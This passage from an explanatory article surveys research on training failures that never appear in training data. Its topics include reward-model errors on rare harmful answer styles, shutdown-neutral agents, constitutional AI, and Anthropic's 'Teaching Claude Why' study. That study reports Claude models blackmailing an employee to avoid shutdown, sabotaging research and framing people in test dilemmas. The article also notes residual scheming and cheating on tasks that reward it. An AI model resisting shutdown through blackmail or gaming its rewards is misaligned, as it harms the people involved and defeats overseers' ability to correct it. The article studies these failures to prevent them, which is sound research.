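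Their main condition applies when a high-regret policy's behaviour makes up less than a fraction ε of the training data. There is then a reward model that has an average error of at most ε but still rates that policy as the best one. The reward model can be accurate about everything else and very wrong about the bad policy's behaviour, because the training data contains so little of that behaviour.

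Their example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The chatbot could give a harmful answer in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. Suppose the correct reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a harmful answer, and one training example in 10,000 is a harmful answer in the emoji style. A reward model that assigns 2 to those answers and gets everything else right has an average error of only 0.0002. The policy that maximises this reward always gives the harmful answer with emojis.

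Adding training data in a rare style would correct the reward model's errors on that style, but there may be too many rare styles to cover. If there are 101 separate styles of harmful answer, at least one must make up less than 1 percent of the data, however the developers choose it. So no dataset guarantees safety when the reward model has an average error of 1 percent, because the errors could be concentrated in that style.

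A small enough error guarantees a good policy if every combination of state and action has some probability in the data, but the permitted error is proportional to the probability of the rarest combination. If that probability is one in a billion and the developers want a regret below 0.1, the formula guarantees it only if the average error is below about 0.00000000007. The researchers prove that no formula could raise this limit by more than a factor of about 1.4.

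The KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. With β = 1, an answer that starts at one in a million needs a reward about 14 points above the rest to reach a probability of one half. An error of that size can be almost invisible in comparisons, because an answer this rare appears in very few of them and the Bradley–Terry formula never predicts a probability above 1, however extreme the reward. Fluri and colleagues prove that a reward model can predict people's choices almost perfectly on average and still lead to a bad policy, if for every prompt the starting model gives some bad answer a low enough probability.

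These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model could fit the data, but not that training would produce it. The researchers say deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they call their results weak evidence that current methods aren't mature enough for high-stakes use. The policy also has to sample the mistake before training can reinforce it, which is more likely with longer training or if something else makes the emoji answer more common.

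### Judging the decision or its outcome

The comparisons can also be ambiguous. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example from poker. One player holds a seven and a two of different suits, a very weak hand, and another holds two aces. Both bet heavily before the shared cards appear, and the weak hand wins. Someone judging the outcome will prefer the winner's play, while someone judging the decision will prefer the other player's, because betting on aces is usually right.

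Whether raters judge outcomes or decisions matters a great deal for failures that never occur during training. Suppose a coding assistant sometimes deletes a database without checking for a backup, and there is no backup in one case in 1,000. In the other 999, skipping the check saves time and does no harm, so a rater who judges outcomes will prefer the version that skips it. A rater who judges decisions will mark it down every time, so training can discourage skipping the check before any data has been lost.

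Judging decisions works only if the judge knows about the risk and the assistant makes the risky decision during training. It doesn't distinguish short-and-wait from short-and-enter, because both make the same decisions on every training trip.

### Preferences between trajectories of equal length

A more ambitious idea is to train a general pattern of preferences from which good behaviour in untrained choices follows logically. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to shutdown in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They want an agent to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, it would prefer collecting three coins to two if it is shut down after eight steps either way, but have no preference between being shut down after four steps and after eight.

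Preferences here are defined by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. These preferences violate completeness, the first von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, so the agent can't be described as maximising expected utility.

To train this pattern, the researchers run an agent through the same small grid many times in a row and lower the reward for lengths that it has already chosen often. In run *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

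λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) · *c*/*m*

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *N* is the number of earlier runs with the same length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most coins the agent could collect at the chosen length. Dividing by *m* keeps a long run from earning more reward just because it offers more coins.

For example, suppose there are two lengths and two runs, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects the most it can for its chosen length.

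| How the agent chooses lengths | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| The same length in both runs | 1.949 |
| At random in each run | 2.001 |
| A different length each time | 2.054 |

Alternating between the lengths would be best, but the agent can't tell one run from another, so the best it can do is choose at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one run, every optimal policy chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible at each.

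They tested this in nine grids. In their main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin it can get is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The agents learned to collect coins effectively and to vary the length of their runs. They didn't need many more runs to learn to collect coins than agents with an ordinary reward did.

Thornley and colleagues address the worry that an agent that presses a button at random may not be safe. They say real choices are different, because every option leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. They argue that, under some further conditions, an agent with these preferences will be neutral, meaning it will never sacrifice anything to make an early or a late shutdown more likely.

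Suppose an agent will collect 2 coins if it is shut down early and 10 if it is shut down late, and the two are equally likely. It can pay 1 coin to cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10 percent. An ordinary agent, which maximizes its average, pays because that average rises from 6 to 8.2 coins. An agent that is neutral about when it is shut down compares only outcomes with the same shutdown time. It doesn't pay, because paying would leave it with 1 coin instead of 2 after an early shutdown and 9 instead of 10 after a late one.

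If the argument holds, nobody needs to train the agent on each way of resisting shutdown. But the argument assumes that the agent has the pattern of preferences in the real world as well as in training, and that it satisfies the further conditions. It also assumes that the agent must give something up to resist shutdown, because neutrality rules out only that kind of resistance.

The experiments show that the reward can produce the pattern, but not that the pattern generalises. The agents' policies were tables, not neural networks, so nothing they learned could carry over to a new situation. Thornley and colleagues criticise an older proposal, safe interruptibility, because an agent never rewarded for avoiding shutdown might still learn to resist it in deployment. An agent that was neutral throughout training could also come to resist shutdown later, especially if its neutrality depended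 on a cue typical of training.

### Written principles

A written principle can apply to an unlimited number of events. "Don't destroy anything you can't restore" covers the live database, the laboratory experiment and many things its author never thought of. How much this helps depends on how training uses the principle.

In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers in place of human labellers, as *Self-CTRL* (2026) notes, using a written list of principles. This reduces the human labour needed for judging, but if the judge sees only the trained model's own answers, a failure that never appears among them still gets no score. Deliberative alignment teaches the trained model to reason about the rules, so it can apply one in a situation that training never contained. In the Apollo and OpenAI study, however, this method only partly removed scheming.

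*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) tests a similar skill by training models to reason about a list of principles in the prompt, then giving them new principles. The trained models followed the new principles better than models that were only told to reflect on them, winning between 66.8 and 86.9 percent of comparisons. They also committed fewer serious violations, including in subject areas not covered in training. This is encouraging, but win rates are relative, so a model can win most comparisons and still break a rule in rare cases.

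*Self-CTRL* trains a model so that the principles it reports agree with the way it responds. The researchers used 756 examples from eight categories of request, such as attempts to elicit hate speech, and kept two categories out of training. Agreement improved on those two as well. However, a model can increase agreement by describing its bad behaviour accurately, so greater agreement doesn't always mean safer behaviour.

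### Reasons and examples

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compares principles with examples most directly. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads a company's email and learns that the employee about to shut the model down is having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him.

The researchers' explanation fits the pattern of an unvisited state. Nearly all of the models' harmlessness training consisted of chat without tools, while the dilemmas required them to act on their own with tools. They think the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

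They then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each copy misbehaved, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

| Additional training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its values | about 3% |
| The same, with explanations, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
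| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant doing the right thing in very similar situations helped surprisingly little. Examples that also gave good reasons helped much more. The most interesting result for unseen failures came from advice data, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on this data improved the model's own actions as much as training on 28 times as much data about similar dilemmas. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

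Training on the similar dilemmas generalised less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on a test can therefore hide the misbehaviour that the test was meant to detect.

The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of reasons. To produce the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Training on the unrevised answers, which also gave advice about ethical dilemmas, resulted in a rate of 19 percent, nearly as high as with no additional training. The quality of the answers was therefore crucial, but the researchers can't fully explain which part of that quality mattered.

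### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. This material resembled pretraining text rather than conversations. Training on it reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. This effect is the reverse of emergent misalignment, in that a general change in the model's predictions about how an AI behaves affects its specific actions.

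The researchers found that models with better recall of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, although a model could learn to recite such a document without acting on it. The models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so some separation remained between knowing the document and adopting it.

Most of these experiments used imitation or plain text, but two used rewards. In one, the researchers gave some copies of a model the constitution documents, then trained all the copies with reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The copies that had seen the documents kept their advantage. In the other, the researchers took reinforcement learning tasks with harmful chat requests and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools, which were never useful. They left the requests unchanged. Misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell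 faster with the altered tasks than with ordinary chat alone. The improvement was small, but it is direct evidence that reward-based training can reduce a failure in situations that were absent from the training.

The failures in these tests were common at the start, so the tests can't show what happens to a failure that occurs once in a million cases. The models could not have read about the blackmail test in pretraining, but they may still have recognised that the situation was artificial. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.
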